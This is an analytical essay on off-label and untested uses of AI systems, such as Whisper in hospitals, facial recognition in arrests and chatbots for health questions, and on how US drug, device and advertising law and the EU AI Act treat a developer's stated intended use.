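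In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi, Schellmann and colleagues (2024) measured the problem in transcripts of 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1.4 per cent of the transcripts contained phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and the rate was somewhat higher for speakers with aphasia. The researchers judged that 38 per cent of the invented passages could do harm, for example by adding violence or a false claim about someone.

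Some engineers told the Associated Press that they had found inventions in half or more of their transcripts. This is compatible with the study's lower rate, because the engineers counted whole recordings rather than short segments. If each segment independently has a 1.4 per cent chance of containing an invention, a consultation of 60 segments has about a 57 per cent chance of containing at least one. The true figure for a consultation could be much lower, because hospital recordings may differ from those in the study and errors probably cluster in recordings with long pauses. Nobody has published a count of patients injured by such errors, and it would be hard to produce one because the recordings are gone.

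There is better evidence for the benefit. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use Nabla's product, one from Microsoft, or neither. Doctors with Nabla's product cut their note-writing time by about 9.5 per cent relative to those with neither. Doctors reported occasional inaccuracies that mattered clinically. The trial tested a finished product, so it cannot show how Whisper alone would perform. It is the kind of evidence a drug company would submit for an indication, but it came after the product was already in widespread use.

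### Facial recognition as proof of identity

Police forces use facial recognition to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. Developers and police policies generally treat the result as a lead that officers must corroborate. Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs collected from the web, tells police not to use its results as evidence in court. In 2019 the Michigan State Police ran a search for Detroit detectives investigating a theft of watches. Its report stated in capital letters that the result was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause for an arrest. The report named an innocent man, Robert Williams, and Detroit police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020.

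An example with invented numbers shows the reason for the restriction. Suppose the culprit's photograph is in the database for 40 per cent of searches, and the software ranks it first in 90 per cent of those. If the software always returns a best match, that match will be the culprit in only 36 per cent of searches. In most of the others, the culprit is not in the database, and the software has returned the person who looks most like the culprit.

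Detectives often check the match by showing a witness a set of photographs that includes the person the software picked, as they did with a store's security contractor in the Williams case. This makes matters worse, because the witness may well choose that person for the same reason the software did, a close resemblance. Officers then appear to have two pieces of evidence, although the second largely repeats the first.

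*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025), examined 23 police departments with detailed records. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. The reporters knew of at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide. Others have emerged since, including the 2025 arrest in New York of Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described.

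The count of eight is a minimum, because many departments do not record their searches or tell defendants about them, and an innocent person who accepts a plea bargain may never be counted. The number of searches nationwide is also unknown, so nobody can calculate how often officers skip the required corroboration.

Evidence of benefit is similarly incomplete. The New York police reported 9,850 requests for searches in 2019 and 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. These figures show how often the software produced a lead, but not how many cases would have gone unsolved without it. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (Johnson and colleagues, 2024) compared 268 cities over time and found lower rates of homicide and other serious violence where police had adopted the technology. An earlier study by some of the same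 researchers found that adoption was associated with wider racial disparities in arrests. Cities that buy facial recognition probably differ from others in other ways, so neither study establishes its effect. Officers who follow the rule should still get most of any benefit, because a lead they corroborate can still solve the case.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

OpenAI's January 2026 report *AI as a Healthcare Ally* said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health care, and that these questions made up over 5 per cent of all messages. About seven in ten of these conversations took place outside normal clinic hours. The same month, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a section that can connect to medical records, and said that 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. These are the company's own counts, published while it was promoting a health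 product, but even if they were large overestimates, tens of millions of people would still be asking ChatGPT about health.

OpenAI invites people to ask about test results, prepare for appointments and compare insurance plans, but it also states that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. A person who lists symptoms and asks whether to go to hospital could reasonably think the invitation covers that question.

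Anil, Maramba and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that a model intended to inform diagnosis or treatment is likely to count legally as a medical device, while one intended for general health information may not. They reviewed 24 studies of chatbots answering patients' questions about long-term conditions. The models did well on general topics but worse on specialised ones, and often cited unreliable sources. All 24 studies assessed the chatbots' answers, most of them using small panels of experts, so they provide little evidence about what happens to patients who follow the advice.

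A randomised study came closer to actual use. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult a language model, and the control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People who consulted them named one in fewer than 34.5 per cent, and were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek help. Participants often left out important details or overlooked a correct suggestion. The study used GPT-4o and other models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from users.

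In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the newer product on scenarios written by doctors. It handled textbook emergencies such as stroke well, but recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of the emergencies overall. Real users might add details or ask again, so this figure does not measure how often people come to harm.

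Injuries appear mainly in case reports. In one from 2025, a 60-year-old man replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. Such reports show that harm can occur, but nobody reports the cases in which a chatbot persuaded someone to see a doctor in time. The benefit is just as hard to measure. A person who can't reach a doctor at night may otherwise use a search engine or guess, and no large trial has yet compared health outcomes for people with and without a general chatbot.

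### Limiting off-label use of AI devices

Most proposals to control off-label use of AI concern medical devices, which have an approved purpose. In *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, Davis (2024) proposes leaving doctors free to use devices off-label but requiring any company seeking approval for an AI device to consider its foreseeable off-label uses and their dangers, and disclose them in the user manual. The FDA would impose this requirement through a binding rule instead of guidance, review the rule perhaps every five years, and monitor devices after approval. State medical boards could require doctors to take courses on AI.

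Davis argues that doctors are less able to judge an AI device than a drug. Medical schools teach pharmacology, and a doctor can often reason from a drug's known effects to a new use. But a doctor who wants to try a program meant for adult chest X-rays on a child may be unable to tell which image features the program relies on. It may even be unclear whether a device uses AI. In a sample of 119 devices, Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs found 15 whose makers advertised AI features that FDA's clearance documents did not mention.

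The disclosure rule would suit a device like this, because its maker can foresee that hospitals will try it on children, and can test it on a few hundred children's X-rays and print the result. But if companies listed every conceivable misuse to protect themselves from lawsuits, doctors would face the kind of excessive warnings they already ignore on drug labels. The case for monitoring is weaker where it relies on devices continuing to learn after sale, because most AI devices FDA has authorised don't change until the manufacturer updates them.

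Davis's plan leaves out the payer, who often limits off-label prescribing in practice. *Association of Supporting Trial Evidence and Reimbursement for Off-Label Use* examined the records of 3,046 Swiss cancer patients. Doctors made 695 requests for reimbursement of off-label treatment; 64 per cent succeeded, 27 per cent failed, and the rest had no recorded decision. Such a request makes someone other than the prescriber consider the use before it becomes routine. A hospital, by contrast, can run Whisper at almost no cost and needs nobody to approve the spending.

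### When there is no list of approved uses

Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford could calculate an off-label rate of 21 per cent because every drug had a list of indications and every use in their survey had a diagnosis. For a general chatbot, the rate depends on how "off-label" is defined. If it means any use without an approved indication, every ChatGPT conversation is off-label. If it means breaking the usage policy, asking about one's own symptoms does not count, because the policy restricts customers who provide tailored medical advice to others. If it means seeking a diagnosis from a product "not intended" for one, health-related off-label use makes up somewhere between zero and about 5 per cent of messages, and finding the actual figure would require reading the conversations.

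The term "off-label" is clearest where a developer or deployer has set a specific limit. An officer who makes an arrest on an uncorroborated match has skipped a required step, much like a doctor who exceeds the approved dose. The term is slightly less clear for Whisper, because OpenAI advised against high-risk use without defining it, and a company could argue that a transcript is not a decision. For health questions to ChatGPT, OpenAI has drawn the line between information and diagnosis, and a single conversation can cross that line several times.

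"Untested" is a more accurate word than "off-label" for uses that a developer has neither tested nor ruled out. It also draws attention to the strength of the evidence, which mattered most in Quebec, where off-label use with strong evidence was not measurably riskier than on-label use. A hospital choosing a transcription tool would learn more from the tool's error rate in recorded consultations than from whether the model card mentions medicine.

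## Rules on what the seller may claim

A doctor who prescribes trazodone off-label for insomnia breaks no law, but a manufacturer whose sales staff urged doctors to do so could face prosecution. US law treats the two differently because a doctor decides for one patient, whereas a company that could freely advertise an unproven use would have little reason to pay for a trial of it. No similar rule governs the marketing of general-purpose AI models. However, part of the law behind the drug rule already applies to software, because that part depends on what a seller intends people to do with a product.

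### How promotion makes a drug misbranded

Congress never expressly banned off-label promotion. Judge Denny Chin (2012), in *United States v. Caronia*, explained how prosecutors get to the same result:

1. Selling a misbranded drug is a crime, and a drug is misbranded if its labelling lacks "adequate directions for use". FDA takes this to mean directions that let a layperson use the drug safely for its intended purposes.
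2. Those purposes depend on what the company and its representatives say and do. If a representative recommends a sleep drug for chronic pain, chronic pain becomes an intended use.
3. The labelling contains no directions for chronic pain. The company can't simply add some, because FDA has to approve the text and wants evidence first.
4. By shipping the drug, the company has therefore sold a misbranded product. This is a misdemeanour, or a felony if the company meant to defraud.

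The tablets are the same before and after the sales visit. Judge Debra Ann Livingston, who dissented from Chin's opinion, pointed out that a hardware store may sell turpentine but may not label it as a remedy for every sore and pain, since that claim would make it an unapproved drug.

### How FDA infers what a seller intends

FDA defines intended use in almost identical words for drugs and devices. In the Federal Register (2021), it listed three kinds of evidence: the seller's statements, the product's design or contents, and the circumstances of distribution. One court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent". In another case, people sold balloons of nitrous oxide in the car park at a rock concert, and the court thought the lack of a label might strengthen the case against them. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense marked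 "not for human consumption", and a website sold the active ingredient of Viagra "for research only". Juries convicted the sellers in both cases.

A company's knowledge of how customers use its product is weaker evidence of intent. FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* quotes an older sentence in the regulation that required a manufacturer to supply adequate labelling for any other use it knew about. Read literally, this made a company responsible for off-label prescribing it had merely heard of. FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015, adopted different wording in 2017 that never took effect, and settled the matter in 2021. Under the present text, a company is not considered to intend an unapproved use solely because it knows that health professionals prescribe or use its approved product that way. FDA added that it would not count safety warnings about an off-label use as evidence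 of intent. Counting them would have given companies a reason not to warn doctors.

This exception would give a chatbot developer little protection. It covers only products that FDA has approved, cleared or exempted from review, and only their use by health professionals. A general chatbot meets neither condition when a member of the public asks it about a rash. FDA could therefore cite OpenAI's count of people who ask about health care as evidence of what ChatGPT is for. The count alone would not be enough, because people also type their symptoms into search engines, and FDA does not treat a search engine as a medical device on that basis.

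### Why the settlements were so large

The biggest payments are due in large part to the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who causes a false bill to reach the federal government. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, and Medicaid generally pay for a drug only if FDA has approved it for the patient's condition or a recognised reference work supports the use. A company that persuades doctors to prescribe a drug for other uses can be liable for the resulting bills. The government can recover three times its loss plus a penalty for each claim. Employees who know about the scheme can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

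Suppose Medicaid pays $100 each for 100,000 such prescriptions. Triple damages come to $30 million, and a penalty of roughly $14,000 per claim adds $1.4 billion. A court might never award that much, but few companies would risk a trial.

Pfizer paid $2.3 billion in 2009 in a case centred on the painkiller Bextra, which it had promoted for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve on safety grounds. GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion after promoting the antidepressant Paxil for children, among other offences. Part of that sum settled claims about pricing and unreported safety data, so the amount paid for off-label promotion alone was smaller. Sales of Paxil and two other drugs in the case came to about $28 billion over the years the settlement covered. Much of that revenue came from approved uses, but the company could afford even the largest settlement of its kind.

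This form of enforcement would rarely work against a chatbot, because nobody bills Medicare for its answers. A tool like Ghassemi's billing model is an exception, because if it overbilled for some conditions, the errors would reach the government as claims.

### The free-speech challenge

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative whose active ingredient, GHB, is known as a date-rape drug. FDA had approved it for certain symptoms of narcolepsy, required a boxed warning, and allowed only one pharmacy in the country to distribute it. In 2005 a doctor working with investigators recorded Caronia recommending it for fibromyalgia, chronic pain and other unapproved conditions, and advising on which diagnosis codes to use for insurance. Caronia's employer and a doctor it paid to give talks pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug.

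A federal appeals court in New York voted two to one to overturn the conviction, holding that it punished speech protected by the First Amendment. The majority applied the usual test for commercial speech. If the speech concerns a lawful activity and does not mislead, the government may restrict it only to serve a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest and go no further than necessary. The court accepted that keeping drugs safe and effective is a substantial interest, but held that the ban on off-label promotion failed the rest of the test. Doctors could lawfully prescribe Xyrem off-label and academics could lawfully recommend it, so the court doubted that silencing only the manufacturer would reduce such use. The ban also kept information from the doctors making the decision.

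The court also thought the government had narrower options, such as requiring disclaimers, grading off-label uses by safety, making companies list every use they have in mind when they first apply for approval, capping off-label prescriptions, or prohibiting the most worrying uses. Some of these would restrict medical practice far more than the promotion ban does. The ban leaves doctors free to prescribe off-label, but a cap would deny a drug to a patient whose doctor had good reason to choose it.

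Livingston argued that Caronia's words were evidence of the crime, not the crime itself, and that courts likewise use defendants' statements to prove motive. An ACLU writer who works on commercial speech still called the decision "probably right". The two sides disagree mainly about what the promotion ban is for. The ban is an indirect way to reduce off-label prescribing, as the majority held. But if its purpose is to make companies test a use before they sell the drug for it, companies are the right party to restrict, and academics' freedom to speak does not weaken the ban.

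The ruling covers only truthful promotion of an approved drug for a lawful use. Prosecutors did not argue that Caronia had misled anyone, although he called Xyrem "a very safe drug" despite its boxed warning, and they might have won if they had. In 2015, in a case that the drug company Amarin brought against FDA, a trial judge, Engelmayer, applied the ruling and read it as also barring the use of truthful promotion to prove intent. According to the Federal Register, the appeals court wrote a year later that it had left open the possibility of using such promotion to prove intent. FDA has kept its rules and still treats promotional statements as evidence of intended use.

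An AI company that marketed an unauthorised medical chatbot would have a weaker defence than Caronia did, because the drug he promoted was already lawfully on sale. In a 2008 case about a steriliser that FDA had not cleared, another appeals court found that there was "no lawful activity for speech to promote".

### What companies may tell doctors

FDA lets companies share some information about off-label uses. Its guidance *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses* (2025) covers material that a company sends, unprompted, to professionals who prescribe or administer its products. A company may share journal articles, clinical guidelines, textbooks and material from digital reference services, along with its own presentation of them. If the company follows the recommendations, FDA does not intend to treat the sharing alone as evidence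 of a new intended use. The law firm King & Spalding, in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses (SIUU)* (2025), says the final guidance further expands what companies may volunteer.

The studies must be scientifically sound. FDA usually regards randomised, double-blind trials as the most rigorous for drugs, but it also accepts well-designed observational studies. If a study is too flawed to interpret, the company should not send it, even if it discloses every flaw. The company must also give doctors what they need to judge a study's weaknesses, and consider current scientific knowledge each time it sends the material. Similarly, most of the doctors questioned by Chansky and colleagues wanted companies to disclose studies with contrary results.

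Under this policy, the maker of an AI device cleared for adult chest X-rays could send radiologists a sound study of the device in children. It could not send the study to parents, because the policy covers only communication with health professionals. Most health chatbot marketing targets the public, who are less able than professionals to spot a weak study.

### When a chatbot recommends the drug

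A chatbot may also recommend an off-label use of a drug that its developer doesn't sell. Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations*, tested this with Claude 3 Sonnet, a long-superseded Anthropic model. The test imitated a shopping assistant that received a picture of a drug's label and a customer's question. Combining 100 question templates with 143 known off-label uses of 35 products produced 14,300 questions.

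An automated detector flagged 15.4 per cent of the answers as containing off-label recommendations. People checked a sample of 2,000 answers and found that about 86 per cent of the detector's flags were correct and that it caught about 80 per cent of the real cases. The true rate was therefore probably about 16 per cent (15.4 × 0.8575 ÷ 0.8047 ≈ 16.4). Every question concerned a known off-label use, so the rate in ordinary conversation would be lower.

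Lopez-Martinez, who worked at Amazon, calls chatbot answers that suggest off-label uses "off-label promotion" and treats them as a regulatory problem. The term fits poorly, because the FDA looks at the intent of those responsible for a drug's labelling, and Anthropic does not make drugs. An answer that suggests the blood-pressure drug prazosin for nightmares after trauma is closer to a colleague's recommendation, and may be just as good or bad. The promotion rules would be much easier to apply if the drug's manufacturer ran the chatbot or paid for the answer.

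### OpenAI's policy and its health marketing

OpenAI bans tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence, including much medical and legal advice, unless a licensed professional is involved. When it launched ChatGPT Health, it invited questions about test results and let users connect their medical records, but said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

The policy and the launch are mostly consistent. In both, OpenAI leaves diagnosis and treatment to professionals. Nobody needs a licence to explain what a blood test measures or to help a patient write questions for a doctor. The clause on licensed advice is also aimed at customers who build services for others, some of whom may be less careful than OpenAI.

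The word "tailored" causes difficulty because the main reason to connect medical records is to make the answers fit the person asking. If ChatGPT Health explains why one user's iron level has fallen over three tests, the answer is tailored, and whether it requires a licence depends on how close it comes to naming a cause. OpenAI has also publicised how often people ask ChatGPT about health outside clinic hours, when a professional is least likely to be involved.

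OpenAI has gone further in its launches than in its policy. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it described the model as its best yet for health questions, and its broadcast featured a cancer patient who had used ChatGPT to understand a biopsy report and weigh up radiotherapy. If a drug representative told doctors a similar story about an unapproved use, prosecutors would treat it as evidence of intent. OpenAI could fairly reply that the patient's doctors still treated her, and that it was advertising ChatGPT as a way for patients to be better informed.

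### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

Under US law, software is a medical device if its seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted several kinds of software in 2016, and in January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness and clinical decision support, two areas that matter for chatbots.

The wellness exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. A chatbot that suggests a bedtime routine qualifies. FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk products whose sellers link healthy habits to a chronic disease, if the link is well accepted.

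The exemption for decision support has four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic devices, or similar patterns of data.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, without having to rely mainly on the software.

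A chatbot for patients fails the third condition, however good its answers are. A chatbot for doctors may meet it, but the fourth is hard for a language model to meet. A doctor can check a guideline that the model cites, but the model's explanation of how it used a patient's details may not match how it produced the answer. Under the 2026 guidance, FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software for giving a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

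FDA's wellness policy has also changed, and the seller's wording now matters more. In July 2025 FDA warned Whoop, which makes fitness bands, that its blood-pressure feature was an unauthorised device, although the company presented it as a wellness tool, on the grounds that estimating blood pressure is inherently linked to diagnosing high or low blood pressure. Under the 2026 policy, a non-invasive product that estimates blood pressure can count as a wellness product if the company intends it solely for wellness and it meets other conditions. Whether a product making this measurement qualifies therefore depends on what the seller claims and how the product presents the result.

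ChatGPT Health would struggle to fit entirely within either exemption, since test results often concern disease and the user is a patient. Its position depends largely on OpenAI's statement that it does not intend the product for diagnosis or treatment. FDA could weigh that statement against the product's design and the rest of its marketing. The agency explained in the Federal Register that it may not review a software function that the maker has locked, but the maker must obtain any necessary authorisation before unlocking it. By analogy, a developer whose chatbot reliably declines to diagnose has better evidence of its intent than one whose chatbot diagnoses and then recommends a doctor. FDA takes a similar view of "talk to your doctor" disclaimers in its August 2026 discussion paper.

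### A disclaimer on an "AI Doctor"

Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025) examined a much clearer case in *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*. Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an Android app from a Hong Kong company, had an estimated five million downloads. Its "AI Doctor", based on OpenAI's GPT-4, presented cartoon characters as specialists in different fields. Users spent credits to ask questions. When they first opened the app, it displayed a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional medical advice.

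The researchers tested the app on three invented cases, and two physicians assessed its answers. The app told a user whose chest pain worsened on the stairs to rest and book a cardiologist's appointment, when the right advice was to seek immediate care. It told a user with chest pain and breathlessness after a long flight that the cause might be jet lag, and it suggested light exercise without mentioning the possibility of a blood clot in the lung. These conversations show that the app could give dangerous advice, but not how often it did, because the researchers chose the cases and tested only three.

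Freyer and colleagues conclude that the app is a medical device because of its claimed medical purpose, despite the disclaimer. They do not propose a general rule about disclaimers, but their reasoning implies that a disclaimer should not decide whether a product is a medical device when the rest of the product contradicts it. US courts treated the disclaimers on the incense and the research chemicals the same way. Gilbert holds share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker, so he has a financial interest in stricter enforcement, but the argument does not depend on that.

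If regulators ignored disclaimers, almost any general chatbot could count as a medical device once it answered a medical question, and developers might make their chatbots refuse all such questions. A better test is whether the seller's conduct matches the disclaimer. A general chatbot that makes no medical claims and tells users to go to hospital in an emergency passes more easily than one that introduces itself as a cardiologist.

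The case also shows how a use can change between developer and deployer. Freyer and colleagues note that most suppliers of commercial language models restrict medical advice in their terms, yet the app's maker sold medical advice. Under FDA's regulation, a seller who intends a different use from the original supplier must provide adequate labelling for it. The EU has a similar concept of intended purpose, but the researchers found no evidence that regulators there or in the US had enforced their rules against such apps. They list 16 health products based on language models and found no device approval for any of them.

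### Cases against exaggerated AI claims

For AI products that are not medical devices, the closest equivalent to the promotion rules is the general ban on deceptive advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it and expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. Three of its cases concern claims about what an AI product could do.

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged | Outcome |
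|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its service was "the world's first robot lawyer" | It had not tested whether the output matched a human lawyer's work | $193,000, notice to past subscribers, and no such claims without evidence |
| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition had no racial or gender bias | It lacked evidence for this, and had trained on far fewer faces than it claimed | No unsupported claims about accuracy or bias |
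| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 per cent accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53 per cent | No unsupported claims about accuracy, and notice to customers |

The FTC's order against DoNotPay comes closest to an indication, because the company must prove that its product can do a lawyer's job before claiming that it can. But the order covers only one company and came after customers had paid. A drug company must satisfy the FDA before promoting a use, and its advertisements must describe both risks and benefits fairly. The FTC does not approve claims in advance, and DoNotPay paid less than a ten-thousandth of what GlaxoSmithKline paid.

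The FTC's approach also works best against a specific claim. Workado gave a number that someone could check, but a developer that invites people to "ask anything" has promised very little. The FTC doesn't require anyone to test a product either, so Workado can comply by dropping its wrong accuracy figure without giving customers a correct one.

The FTC has also retreated from punishing sellers for what their customers might do. In 2024 it acted against Rytr over a writing tool that could produce detailed fake reviews, though the complaint did not depend on Rytr having misled its own customers. The FTC set aside the resulting order in December 2025. A developer that knows of a harmful use but does not advertise it therefore faces less risk of FTC action than one that exaggerates how well its product performs a harmless one.

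A 2024 settlement in Texas required disclosures closer to those on a drug label. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000. By the rule of three, it would have needed about 300,000 independent cases without a severe error to support that figure. The state's attorney general alleged that the claim was probably inaccurate. The company agreed to explain how it calculates any such figure and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products, which is information most buyers of AI never receive. It paid no fine and did not admit wrongdoing.

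## Laws that already require AI developers to state intended uses

The Texas settlement binds one company, but a US rule on health records software and the European Union's AI Act would require whole groups of developers to state what their AI is for. The US government will drop its disclosure requirement on 28 December 2026, and the EU has postponed most of its own until December 2027 or later. Medical-device law is older and remains in force, but few of its requirements are specific to AI.

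### What suppliers of health records software had to disclose

Nearly all US hospitals keep patient records in software that meets federal certification standards, partly because some Medicare programmes require it. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets those standards. Its HTI-1 rule, published in January 2024, covers predictive tools that suppliers include in the software, such as a sepsis alert or a score for a patient's risk of returning to hospital. Since January 2025, suppliers have had to show users 31 facts about each tool. ONC first proposed 14, according to Akin Gump's *ONC steps into AI regulation*.

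| Category | Number of facts | What the supplier states |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed and funded the tool, and what its output means |
| Purpose | 4 | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision |
| Cautioned out-of-scope use | 2 | Tasks, settings and patients to avoid; known risks and limitations |
| Development | 4 | Which patients the training data covered, and whether inputs include traits such as race or age |
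| Fairness | 2 | How the developer tried to find and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on data from elsewhere, and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness in each set of test data, and any studies of patients' outcomes |
| Maintenance | 4 | How often someone checks the tool, and its results on the hospital's own data |
| Updates | 2 | When the developer updates the tool and corrects its faults |

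The four facts under "Purpose" closely resemble a drug's indication. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) lists them as the intended use, user, patient and decision-making role. Drug labels have no equivalent of the decision-making role. A score that prompts a nurse to look at a patient needs less evidence than one that replaces the nurse's judgement, so a hospital has to know which kind it is buying.

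"Cautioned out-of-scope use" is less precise. A supplier could use this entry to state both that nobody has tested the tool in children and that it misses half the sepsis cases in intensive care. On a drug label, the first statement would go under specific populations and the second might be a contraindication. The "Unapproved usage" entry that Nsoesie and Ghassemi propose has the same problem.

The larger difference from a drug label is that ONC never judged whether a tool worked. A supplier that had not tested its sepsis alert at a second hospital could mark external validation as unavailable and still sell the alert. HTI-1 is therefore closer to the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which made sellers declare certain ingredients, than to the 1962 law that made them prove a benefit. HTI-1 improved on the drug label in one respect, by making suppliers let selected hospital staff edit and add facts,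 so that a hospital could record how well the tool had worked on its own patients.

### Why the US government is dropping the requirement

In December 2025 the office proposed, as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, to remove all 31 facts and the duty on suppliers to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The office reported suppliers' view that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care (ASTP/ONC, 2025). It had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed an entry, and it knew of no hospital that had dropped a poor algorithm as a result of the information. In HTI-1 it had predicted that better choices of sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years.

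The argument from missing evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody had to publish how often staff opened the entries. There would have been little public evidence whether or not staff used them. The requirement had also been in force for less than a year, and hospitals do not replace their software every year. Still, ONC had justified the cost of HTI-1 with a specific forecast, so it was reasonable to look for signs that the forecast was coming true.

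Suppliers also complained of unequal treatment, because HTI-1 covered tools that came with certified software but not similar tools from other technology companies. ONC agreed that this was a problem but said it had no legal power over the other companies. Politics also mattered, because President Trump had revoked two executive orders that ONC had cited in support of HTI-1 and had told agencies to undo actions that held back American AI.

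ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. It removed 14 certification criteria, down from the 34 the agency had proposed to remove, according to Landi's *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026). The rule still dropped the AI disclosures, although Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed this. Some commenters argued that the disclosures' main readers had been hospital procurement, governance and safety teams rather than clinicians at the bedside.

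The best argument against the repeal is that a purchasing committee reads a document once, with time to ask questions, and then decides for every patient the tool will screen. By contrast, the many doctors who ignored FDA's warnings about cisapride were treating one patient after another.

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) gives the government's estimate of the savings from the whole rule, so it does not show what the 31 facts cost suppliers to provide. The EHR Association (2026), the suppliers' trade body, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations.

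ONC also argued that algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many of these tools fall outside FDA's review, because the law exempts software whose advice a clinician can check. The discrimination rule requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs. Hospitals got that information through HTI-1. From 28 December, the effective date in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, they will still have this duty but will have to ask suppliers for the information. A large hospital group can write all 31 items into its purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

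### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than health care. It places duties on the "provider", the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A company that builds a service on someone else's model is the provider of that service. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital or an employer. A person at home who asks a chatbot about a rash has no duties under the Act.

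Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that regulators must look for this purpose in the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the provider's sales material. Because sales material counts, a provider's marketing can contradict its manual, as in US device law.

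The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The word "misuse" is misleading, because the definition includes well-meant use that a doctor would call off-label. If a hospital is likely to try a high-risk X-ray program for adults on children, its provider has to consider what could go wrong before selling it. A drug company does not have to study likely off-label uses before approval. Davis's proposal for AI devices in the United States would add a duty similar to the Act's.

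These duties mainly concern high-risk systems. The Act treats a system as high-risk if it has a listed purpose, such as deciding who gets a job, a loan or a university place, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The provider must write instructions for use that include:

- the intended purpose
- the accuracy found in testing
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger people's health, safety or rights
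- how well the system performs for particular groups, where relevant
- the human oversight it needs

The instructions that the EU requires from AI providers are close to a drug label, with two differences. For most of the listed purposes, the provider checks its own compliance, so the text lacks the independent review that makes a drug label trustworthy. Deployers must also follow the instructions, whereas a doctor may prescribe off-label. If a provider defines the purpose too narrowly, deployers therefore lose useful applications that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

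Providers have a reason to word the stated purpose carefully, because it can determine whether the high-risk rules apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, in its reasons for the amendments, that a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only improves a machine's efficiency does not count. A manufacturer may therefore avoid the high-risk rules by describing a component as a convenience, although the law also counts a component as safety-related if its failure would endanger people.

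### When a new use makes someone the provider

Under the Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The original provider no longer has those duties for that version, but it must still hand over information and give reasonable technical help, unless it clearly stated that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Drug law has no equivalent of this EU rule. If it did, a doctor who prescribed trazodone for insomnia would have to take on the manufacturer's role and assemble the evidence for that use. The rule makes more sense for software than it would for medicine, because a company can apply a system to thousands of people in an afternoon, and no medical board supervises the company. But the rule may also deter a careful deployer who has found a better use for a system and is willing to test it.

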